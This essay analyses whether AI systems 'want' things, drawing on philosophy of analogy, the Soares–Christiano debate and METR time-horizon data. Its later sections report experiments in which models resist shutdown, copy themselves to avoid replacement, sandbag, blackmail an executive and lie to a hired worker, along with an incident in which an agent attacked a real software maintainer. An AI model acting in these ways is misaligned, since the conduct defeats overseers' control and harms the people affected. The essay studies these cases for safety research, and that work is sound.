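The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a fairly stable property of each model. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

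Everitt and colleagues measured only the models' pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their output short and finish promptly. A model that does poorly at building a tall tower because it stops measuring early may therefore be very good at pursuing brevity. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how hard a current agent will try. But *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) still found gaps between models' basic abilities and their performance as agents on banking tasks.

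In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, move one step at a time across a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. "It heads for the goal square" therefore describes the model's behaviour well but incompletely.

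They also trained classifiers to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of the mistakes therefore look like the result of an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is only correlational so far, because simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change what the model did.

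### The chess engine

The best way to predict a strong chess program's next move is to ask which move would make it most likely to win. Yudkowsky and Soares give this advice in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, also from the supplement, and it works very well as long as the game lasts. But if someone sweeps the pieces off the table, the program will do nothing, whereas a keen human player will protest or set them up again.

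The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* lists other things a player trying to win might do that the program doesn't, such as complaining when its opponent makes an illegal move, setting traps for weaker players or looking for more games. The program doesn't even have the information that the positions it receives come from the same game. The post concludes that "trying to win" describes the program's moves rather than the program itself, because the description predicts nothing beyond the board.

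An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied that chess programs are safe because they can do so little, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". If a program has few possible outputs, one can list them all in advance and see whether any would do harm. Nobody can do this for a system that can write any command.

The two sides agree on what the program does, but they use "goal" to cover both strength and breadth. The program steers extremely strongly, since it wins against almost any opponent, but extremely narrowly, since it does so only in legal chess positions. Chess programs show that a machine can pursue an outcome relentlessly without feeling anything, but not that it will do so outside the situations it was built for. They are harmless because they are narrow, so their harmlessness offers no reassurance about an agent that can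 send emails and move money.

The post also predicts that a language model trained to play chess would become good at it without developing a wider desire to win. A researcher could test how broadly the model tries to win by giving it other contests or a chance to cheat.

### A checklist

A useful replacement for "it wants X" has to state which outcome the system steers towards, in what range of situations, for how long, despite which obstacles, and who can change it. The table gives these details for a chess engine and for an imaginary version of the refund agent that "wants to close every ticket before midnight".

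| What to state | Chess engine | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome | A win on the board | Every ticket closed, whether or not the customer has the money |
| In what range of situations | Legal chess positions | All refund requests, including kinds that were not in its tests |
| For how long | One position at a time, until the game ends | Several hundred steps, until midnight |
| Against which obstacles | Any move the opponent makes | A rejected payment, but not a locked account |
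| Changeable by whom | Its programmers | The manager, if the deadline comes from the prompt; otherwise the developer |

The entries for the refund agent make predictions that could be false. If the agent leaves a ticket open because the customer is still waiting for the money, the first entry is wrong. "Closes tickets" and "gets customers their refunds" predict the same behaviour on an ordinary day, so the company has to look at days when payments fail.

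How long an agent keeps pursuing a goal has to be tested separately, because agents can drift from their instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) studied this "goal drift" in agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through how things stand tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore sometimes detect a long-term aim before the task ends, even if it isn't yet clear what the aim is.

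A single run also can't show whether a system's error is predictable. A clock that is always ten minutes slow and a clock that gains and loses time at random may show the same wrong time at noon, but only the first clock's error is predictable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an AI model's error varied from one attempt to the next. Whether larger models erred more or less consistently depended on the experiment. Hägele and colleagues think their results point to a future in which AI sometimes causes industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. An unpredictable agent can still do great harm, and fixing the cause of one accident will do less to prevent the next than it would with a consistent agent, because the next may happen somewhere else.

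The description should also specify the obstacles. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to that goal when the experimenters pressured them to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could read the record of its actions, they often drifted too. Someone who had tested them only under direct pressure might have called them steadfast and then used them in a team where agents read one another's notes, which could lead them to drift.

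Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and having the system turn it into actions. A manager who rewrites the prompt changes only the second step. If she removes the midnight deadline and the refund agent slows down and takes more care, her instruction caused the hurry. If it keeps rushing, the cause is probably its training or another instruction in its files, and she will need the developer's help to find out which.

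## Checking arguments about danger for a shift in meaning

The company can't tell from how the refund agent behaves when a payment fails whether the agent would let someone switch it off. To connect the two, people usually add a general premise, such as that anything that wants something will resist being stopped. The argument then uses "wants" twice, once about the agent and once in the premise, and it works only if the word means the same thing both times.

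Here is a similar argument about a sitting room: "Anything light is easy to carry. This room is light, because it has big windows. So this room is easy to carry." Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true. Logicians call the term that links two premises the middle term. If its meaning changes between the premises, the argument has four terms instead of the required three, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

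The shift in meaning is easy to spot in the sitting room example because brightness and weight are unrelated, but it is harder to spot when a word's meanings are related. Cajetan, citing Aristotle, warns that even experts can miss the shift when the meanings are related by analogy.

### Cajetan's rule

Scotus had argued that analogical words always cause this fault. Cajetan reports the argument in *The Analogy of Names* with this example: every simple perfection (a good quality that includes no defect) is in God, wisdom is a simple perfection, so wisdom is in God. If "wisdom" in the second premise means human wisdom, it means something else in the conclusion. If it means God's wisdom, the argument fails in its purpose, which was to learn about God from human wisdom.

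Cajetan answers that an argument using an analogical word can be valid if its conclusion rests only on what makes the cases alike. He reasons that whatever belongs to a thing because of that likeness also belongs, in proportion, to anything like it in the same respect. He agrees with Scotus that the argument fails if we take the word for what differs between the cases.

He supports this with Aristotle's comparison of a cuttlefish's internal shell, a fish's spine and a bone. The three have no single nature, but some properties follow "as if one such nature existed". Bones stiffen an animal's body, so we can expect the shell to stiffen the cuttlefish's. Many bones also contain marrow, but that gives us no reason to expect marrow in the shell, because marrow has nothing to do with the role that bone and shell share.

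Some words have no meaning that can carry over to a different kind of thing. Cajetan's example is "stone", which still implies some imperfection however much one purifies the notion. "Thirst" may be such a word for machines, since it isn't clear that any thirst remains without the dry mouth and the body's need for water. "Pursuit", by contrast, keeps most of its meaning when applied to a machine.

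Two of Cajetan's precautions are useful for arguments about AI. First, people used the name "wisdom" for human wisdom before extending it to other things, so the human case comes to mind first and they easily mistake it for the whole meaning. "Wants" has the same history. Second, one definition can fit two things word for word and still mean something different for each, because the words in the definition may be analogical too. For example, if someone defines wanting as resisting obstacles, the definition fits both a stain that resists washing and a tenant who resists eviction. But "resisting" means something different in the two cases, because only the tenant acts to prevent the outcome, for instance by calling a lawyer.

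When an argument applies a general premise about wanting to a machine, the rule requires us to find out what makes the premise true of people and whether the machine shares that feature.

### The alarmed argument and the dismissive one

A common argument for alarm has this form:

1. AI systems that finish long, difficult tasks want things.
2. Anything that wants things resists correction.
3. So AI systems that finish long, difficult tasks will resist correction.

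The first premise is plausible if "wants" means that the system keeps redirecting its actions towards an outcome when something gets in the way. The second seems plausible because we think of people, who have lasting desires of their own. For example, a man who longs to marry his girlfriend won't take a pill that would end that longing.

But a taxi driver taking you to the station goes round roadworks, tries another street when a lorry blocks the way, and turns back at once if you say you need the airport instead. The driver wants to get you to the station in the sense of the first premise, but doesn't resist correction. The man resists the pill because nobody can change what he wants just by telling him to want something else. The fact that an agent finishes long tasks doesn't show whether it is like him in that respect.

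"Who can change the outcome" is one of the details in the checklist for replacing "it wants X". With those details in place of the verb, the argument becomes longer:

1. The agent steers towards a particular outcome throughout a long task and gets round many kinds of obstacle, including kinds that its developers didn't test.
2. It has information that a correction would make the outcome less likely, and it can do something to prevent the correction.
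3. Neither its instructions nor its training leads it to treat a correction differently from other obstacles.
4. So it will probably try to prevent the correction.

Anyone who doubts this argument can check whether its premises are true of a particular agent. The argument depends most on the premise that the agent treats a correction like any other obstacle, which is the one that is false of the taxi driver. The argument doesn't require the agent to value its own survival. Staying switched on could be an instrumental subgoal, which the agent pursues only because it can't finish the task otherwise.

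The dismissive argument has a similar fault:

1. Computers don't want anything.
2. Only things that want something resist being stopped.
3. So computers won't resist being stopped, and we have nothing to fear from them.

The first premise is most convincing if wanting includes a felt longing, but then the second premise is false. Bindweed presumably longs for nothing, yet it grows back every time a gardener cuts it. The second premise is true only if "wants" covers anything that keeps returning to an outcome. With that broader meaning, somebody has to examine the computer before saying that it doesn't want anything.

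The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow, because a machine can do harm without resisting anyone. A faulty program that controls a hospital drip will stop as soon as a nurse switches it off, but the patient may already have had an overdose. A sound version needs to cover that case too:

1. The agent steers towards its outcome only in a known range of situations, and while in use it will stay within that range.
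2. In those situations, its supervisor can stop it or change the outcome with an instruction.
3. It can't do serious harm before the supervisor has time to give the instruction.
4. So the supervisor can stop it before it does serious harm.

This would be a good reason for calm, and it holds easily for a chess engine. But the premise about time would be much harder to establish for a company's agent that sends hundreds of payments an hour.

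### What Soares and Christiano disagreed about

In 2023, Nate Soares defended a version of the alarmed argument. Language models were then poor at long projects and showed little behaviour that looked like desire, and Soares held that these were more or less the same fact. A long project keeps running into surprises, so nobody can plan all of it in advance. A system that switched to a new target at each surprise would never finish, so to succeed it has to keep returning to the same target.

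Soares said that such a system wants the target "in the behaviorist sense" and made no claim about its feelings. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained the system to pursue. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people wanted good meals and friends who admired them, and they later invented birth control. Developers may similarly build a system that is very good at getting round obstacles, pursues an outcome nobody asked for, and treats their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

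The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that this argument switched between two definitions of "want". If wanting X means that the system, when prompted to get X, proposes good strategies and adapts them to obstacles, then anyone can change what it wants by changing the prompt. But the case for danger needs a system whose wants people can't control or test. Christiano thought most of the argument's force came from conflating these definitions, which he called "a sleight of hand". A model would be like the taxi driver if a developer kept asking it which action would best achieve X as events unfolded, and then asked the same question about Y.

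A defender of Soares replied to similar doubts by separating two questions: whether a system can do a task without wanting that particular outcome, and whether it can do the task without wanting anything at all. A person can work out a plan for some terrible act without wanting to carry it out, but will usually have some other reason for doing so, such as wanting to answer a question. Another participant thought the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A model that answers single questions may show no worrying tendency, but if a loop keeps prompting it for the next step, the model and loop together may behave like something that wants an outcome.

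Christiano can accept the point about loops, since whoever runs the loop also writes the prompt. The distinction between wanting a particular outcome and wanting anything at all is more damaging to his position. Training can leave a tendency that no prompt mentions, such as the robot's learned tendency to head right. If a model succeeds at long tasks because of such a tendency, a new prompt won't remove it. But Soares's argument doesn't show that models succeed for this reason, so Christiano was right that it has a gap.

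An agent may have a lasting want and still not act to protect it. One participant in the discussion remarked that many human wants form and dissolve without a struggle. Someone who cares about getting outdoors every day may lose interest one winter without ever having tried to protect the habit. So someone who argues that an agent is dangerous has to show that its tendency lasts when circumstances change, and separately that the agent acts to protect that tendency.

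### What longer tasks have and have not tested

AI models can now do long tasks that they couldn't do in 2023. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's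 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR had added tasks that should take people far longer, and had found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

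These results support the first premise of the argument for alarm, in the thin sense of "wants". METR gives repeated debugging of a complex system as a typical long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A model that gave up at the first error or got sidetracked would rarely finish. People who were unworried in 2023 because language models couldn't persist at a task can no longer rely on that reason.

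However, the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR warns against reading it as how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so success on a 16-hour task doesn't show that a model pursued anything for 16 hours. The tasks in METR's earlier set were also well specified, with success criteria that a computer could check.

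More importantly, a model's time horizon doesn't measure whether it would accept a correction. If nobody changes the instructions during the test, a model that would drop its task as soon as they changed gets the same score as one that would secretly carry on. Christiano and Soares were arguing about this difference. A participant in their discussion predicted that AIs would manage long tasks without having any general goal that persisted across situations. Models can now do the long tasks, but their time horizons don't show whether they have such a goal.

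METR's own checks are a little more relevant. Before it publishes a result, METR looks for runs in which a model got a good score by exploiting the test rather than doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore those runs. A model that exploits a test is steering towards something other than what the examiners intended, but it might still stop if someone told it to.

The November results also include tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are weak evidence about whether models want things, since a person can be very persistent and still have poor judgment.

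A more direct test would be to give an agent a new, conflicting goal halfway through a long task and check whether any of its later actions still serve the old one. If agents with longer time horizons took more such actions than agents with shorter ones, that would support Soares's link between ability and stubbornness. If they switched just as cleanly, that would support Christiano's view.

### Sceptics who deny a mental state

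People who reject the argument that AI is dangerous all say that AI doesn't want things, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some are denying that a machine has a certain mental state, while others are predicting that it will behave differently. The prediction bears directly on danger, but the denial does so only if there is also a reason to think that the behaviour depends on the missing state.

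Lance Fortnow's complaint that people substitute metaphor for mechanism is mostly a denial that AI systems' behaviour shows agency. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity that very simple instructions can produce behaviour too complex for anyone to understand, and that people shouldn't take their failure to understand it as evidence of agency. Even if an AI seems to pursue goals, Fortnow writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

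This argument is right that complexity doesn't prove a system has goals. The weather is also too complex to understand fully, and it has none. But the repaired argument for alarm requires only an agent that steers towards an outcome, even if the steering comes from training rather than independent agency. One of Fortnow's readers asks whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, something can follow simple instructions at one level and have desires at another.

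Fortnow also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can work out from a program's code how its output will behave. This makes it less reassuring that a computer only follows its instructions, because we may be unable to tell from those instructions whether it will resist correction. Fortnow is still concerned about AI, but worries more about people who misuse it or trust it too much.

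Robin Hill's objection that goals are not volition belongs here too. But as Aquinas's angry dog showed, a lack of volition is no protection.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, sets a demanding condition for caring about anything. He says that an AI would care about surviving only if it had a body organised like a living cell, with parts that depended on one another and on the outside world and that could stop working. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* explains the theory behind this condition. A cell makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It has to let nutrients in but also hold itself together, so conditions around it are good or bad for it.

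Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses any skill it doesn't practise but can overheat when it practises. If someone gave it a job, it might ask whether tomorrow would do. Language models have nothing at stake like this, and the essay says that what a model writes "has no bearing on what it is". (This isn't quite true during training, when the scores for a model's answers determine how its numbers change.)

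The essay concludes that self-preservation can't be a subgoal, and so rejects Geoffrey Hinton's claim that an intelligent agent will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. That conclusion follows only if self-preservation means caring about one's own existence. A courier can guard a sealed parcel without caring what is in it, because the job is to deliver it. Similarly, an agent could protect its own operation until it finished a task, without caring whether it exists. Di Paolo's theory gives no reason to expect the agent to keep protecting itself afterwards, which matters for how long the danger would last.

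### Sceptics who predict different behaviour

Eric Drexler argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that animals and AI systems are shaped by different kinds of selection. An organism that failed to maintain itself passed on no DNA, so self-preservation came first, and animals' other abilities developed because they served survival and reproduction. AI developers select the parameters, designs and training methods that do well on the tasks they care about, and whole systems don't have to survive in order to leave copies of themselves.

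If Drexler is right, an agent should make no effort to save itself when being switched off wouldn't affect its task, and experimenters can check this. Drexler's argument is strong against the claim that machines will fear death because animals do, but much weaker against the claim that self-preservation could arise as an instrumental subgoal. Training that rewards finished tasks could also reward avoiding interruptions, if interruptions happen during training and the system has some way to avoid them. The agent might then learn to keep itself running until the work was done, even though nobody had selected for survival.

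*The Selfish Machine* makes a related comparison with domestication. Darwin distinguished natural selection from the "methodical selection" that breeders practise, and wrote that people select only for their own good. Developers are more like breeders than like nature. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs, which seems reassuring, but Darwin wrote in the same passage that people can act only on "external and visible characters". Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers who score a model's answers are likewise selecting for what they can see, and may get tendencies they didn't choose.

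In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that people who fear a real HAL compare AI too closely with living things. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. Boudry says properly designed AI systems need not develop ambitions of their own, because they have conditional goals that people control from outside.

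A reader of the Human Progress newsletter answered by citing an experiment in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions not to. Boudry replied that the same models comply perfectly when the wording or set-up is different. On this view, the experiment shows behaviour that depends heavily on context, perhaps role-play, rather than a stable drive to stay alive.

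That is a fair reading of what such an experiment can show. An agent may prevent a shutdown because the shutdown would stop its task, or because it would protect itself whatever its task was. Evidence of the first, narrower tendency isn't evidence of the second. But the narrower tendency is enough for the repaired argument, because the person at the switch needs it to work in whatever context the agent is in, and may not know which wording sets off the resistance. A conditional goal also isn't much help if someone else wrote the conditions. Calling a system "properly designed" assumes that developers have succeeded in putting the controls in, which they have to check for each system.

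Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligent agents pursue subgoals the way the argument for alarm assumes. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. People find it more natural to imagine AI pursuing such subgoals because chatbots use language so well, whereas nobody imagines that Sora, a video generator, worries about being switched off before the video is ready.

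The coffee example refutes the claim that anything intelligent must pursue every possible subgoal, but fetching coffee is an easy errand. Someone with a year to build a bridge will secure money, permits and a deputy in case of illness, because the project would probably fail without them. People who fetch coffee also have many other concerns, including what their colleagues would think of them, and a developer can't assume that an agent has anything equivalent. Sora produces a video on request and doesn't act over many steps, so it has little opportunity to prevent anything. An agent with access to a company's servers is a better comparison.

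Mitchell says that if people give AI systems access to a bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". So one can reject the alarmed argument without accepting the dismissive argument's conclusion that AI is harmless.

### Neither a person nor a mere machine

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI as if it were human, and against treating it as a "mere machine", which they call mechanomorphism. They reject both habits even in arguments for their own side. Someone who predicts that AIs will turn on us because they resent working without pay is assuming, without evidence, that AIs have human emotions. It is also a mistake, in their view, to assume that an AI must be like a runaway lawnmower and will carry on with its task without ever realising that people wanted something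 else. They argue that a capable AI would know what its operators meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

Their main example of someone treating a computer as a mere machine is Garry Kasparov. In 1989, when he was world chess champion, an interviewer asked him whether a computer would ever hold the title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous because chess needed intuition and imagination. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn in a way that he thought no computer would, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost to Deep Blue the following year. Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns and no enthusiasm for chess, but by examining enormous numbers of positions it found moves that a person would need intuition to find.

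Both habits appear in the arguments about wanting. The alarmed argument goes wrong when it assumes that an AI's wanting has a human desire's resistance to change as well as its persistence. The dismissive argument repeats Kasparov's mistake of assuming that a machine without the human motive can't do what that motive leads people to do. Mitchell's coffee example is also slightly human-centred, since it uses what people do as a guide to what an AI will do.

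Yudkowsky and Soares have to meet the same standard. They expect an AI that is indifferent to people and may kill them while "pursuing ends of its own". If that phrase means outcomes that training produced and nobody intended, it is a prediction that observation can support or undermine. If it means purposes that the AI has adopted for itself and will defend as a person would, the argument again needs the missing premise about correction. Their warning doesn't supply that premise, because an AI that works like neither a person nor a lawnmower might resist correction more than a person would, or accept it more readily.

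## Finding out whose goal a reported goal is

Several groups have tested whether an AI accepts correction by telling a model that they are about to switch it off. When the model interferes with the shutdown, people often say that it wanted to survive. The experimenters may have written that goal, or something that leads to it, into the prompt. It may also have come from training, or from an observer who described the output with a word that fits it only loosely.

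If a reported goal comes from the prompt, it is borrowed, and the model "wants" it only in the sense that we attribute the want to it. If training left the goal there, it belongs to the system, and we can ask whether it works the way a desire does in a person. If the goal exists only in the observer's description, the model's output resembles wanting the way a painted animal resembles a real one.

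Changing the prompt helps show whether a goal comes from the prompt or from training, as it would with the refund agent's midnight deadline. If a description that mentions no goal, such as "it continues whatever story it has just read", predicts the behaviour equally well, the goal probably comes from the observer.

### The model told that nothing else mattered

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that researchers had said they would replace. Hinton said the chatbot had copied itself to another server, and he concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down".

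Quanta Magazine compared this account with the transcripts of Apollo Research, which ran the experiment in 2024. Apollo had told the model that its goal was to advance renewable energy around the world, that it must achieve this "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. The model then read in a company email that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and would therefore replace the model. The email also included a way for the model to copy itself. When Quanta asked Hinton about the difference, he said he had relied on a paragraph in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's document describing that model's training and tests.

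So the outcome came from the prompt, and copying was a means to it. This experiment fits Hinton's later argument, that an agent will work out for itself that it must survive to reach its goals, better than it fits his remark in the lecture. But it gives that argument little support, because the email already contained much of the reasoning.

The goal can't be attributed to Apollo's researchers either. They wanted to see what the model would do, not to spread wind farms. The goal belonged to an imaginary employer in their script, just as the greed belongs to the character when a chatbot plays a pirate. But a real company could write the same words and mean them. An agent with real tools would then have a goal that came from the company, and a reason to prevent its own replacement.

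Apollo's own report, published in December 2024, has better evidence for Hinton's view. In rare cases, a model schemed when it was given a goal but not told that nothing else mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also deliberately did badly on a test in order to be helpful, a goal that Apollo traced to training and not to the prompt.

Quanta examines an older story in the same way. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, hired a worker on the site TaskRabbit and lied about being a robot. But the plan came from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Its researchers had told the model to hire a person there, given it a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. According to Quanta, they didn't write the lie that GPT-4 had a vision impairment. Quanta explains the lie as the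 statistically likely reason for someone to need such help. That may well be right, but the worker was still deceived.

### What changing the wording did

Palisade Research ran the shutdown experiment that a reader of Human Progress cited to Maarten Boudry. The abstract of its paper reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had a simple task, and some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish it. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message, the opposite of what a developer would hope.

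Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined Palisade's first results in 2025 by building a close copy of the test. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to keep requesting maths problems until there were none left and then submit its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down, so obeying meant losing its work. The researchers then changed the wording and counted how often the model made the next request immediately.

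| What the model was told | Made the request at once |
|---|---|
| Only the shutdown notice | 7% |
| Also, in advance, that a shutdown might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than compliance as a failure, including trying to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

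The model did not resist more when it learned that it would be wiped, and it did not resist once the maths was finished. A model protecting its own existence should have done both. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model was trying to follow two conflicting instructions without knowing which took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which Palisade had also tested, never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clearer wording. One of Palisade's researchers later agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and said Palisade had never claimed otherwise.

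Calling the warned version "ambiguous" is generous, though. One critic compared it to a maths quiz in which the examiner says that someone may come for your pen and that you should let them take it. Hiding the pen would be a strange response. One of the investigators replied that an escape room is a closer comparison, since a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key may be part of the game. The model's written reasoning gives this some support. In the runs where the model didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge 33% of the time without the advance warning and 89% with it.

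The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Palisade's thirteen models differed greatly in how often they interfered when given the same prompt. The difference must come from how developers built and trained the models, particularly how much weight training gave to finishing a task compared with obeying a late instruction.

A model with a run of perfect scores can also still fail on rare occasions. If a model resisted shutdown in three runs out of every thousand, a test of 1,000 runs would still show no resistance about one time in twenty. A company that ran such a model a million times could expect about 3,000 failures. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording reduced the resistance without ending it, and when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried that wording in their copy of the test, it worked less well than their own. They don't claim that their wording would work in a different environment.

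People who accept these numbers still disagree about how reassuring they are. The investigators' side thinks much of the problem becomes manageable if developers can write in plain English that obeying a shutdown comes first, and the model then obeys. A critic answered that an agent doesn't need a lasting goal to be dangerous, because it could work out in every session that staying switched on helps with its task. The critic added that a developer can't list every unwanted step in the prompt. I think the critic is right that a goal taken from the task can be enough, but the experiment shows that one sentence can override it, which we couldn't have assumed beforehand.

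In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic removed the goal from the prompt and told them that the replacement would have exactly the same aims, so the behaviour didn't depend on that goal. Some wrote that they had served the company well and so their removal must be bad for it, some expressed distrust of the description of the new model, and some simply cited the importance of self-preservation. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

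Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story when it produced the blackmail, and had no plan. He says nobody thinks ChatGPT is in love when it writes a love letter. The reader who had cited Palisade replied that if a model can be said to "care" about answering a question, it should also be said to care about avoiding a shutdown that would stop it from answering. That seems fair as a demand for consistency, but it leaves open whether "care" was a good word in either case. If Boudry is right, the model should resist far less in dull surroundings, with no affair and no incriminating email.

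### The attack of July 2026

Some of these doubts don't apply to a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, because the target was real. The models had to solve a "capture the flag" challenge, which means breaking into a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. It adds that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

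In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm. During the attack, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise.

Perhaps, then, the model thought its target was a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the older text with a summary so that the model can carry on. They took the summary from just before the attack, removed the misleading words, and added up to sixteen statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. Then they let the model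 continue for up to 50 rounds, while another program simulated the results so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone real.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. With all sixteen statements in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

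One prohibition stopped most of the attacks, while sixteen statements of fact made no visible difference. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is far too large to be chance. So the behaviour depended much more on instructions than on information about who would get hurt. Operators can use this only up to a point, because nobody writing the rules for a test would think to name every stranger with a software project.

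The model borrowed the goal of capturing the flag from AISI, which had set the task. But nobody at AISI wanted the maintainer attacked, so tracing the goal to AISI doesn't explain the attack, just as tracing a goal to its source didn't explain why the other agent edited its own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them continue the task, which they call "motivated reasoning". They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

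"Motivated" is another mental word, and it rests on a pattern they observed in the models' errors. They listed fifteen kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and so a fair target. In the most common, the model noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI too, though plenty of human programmers keep such files.

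That is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the maintainer really was human. Most arguments that he or she was simulated were therefore bound to be bad, and an unbiased model would also have made more mistakes on that side. Two other results are stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from the same company did, so lack of ability isn't the reason. And when the researchers questioned it after every round of the 25 runs with all sixteen statements, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support the change. A good further test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task that it could finish only if the maintainer were real.

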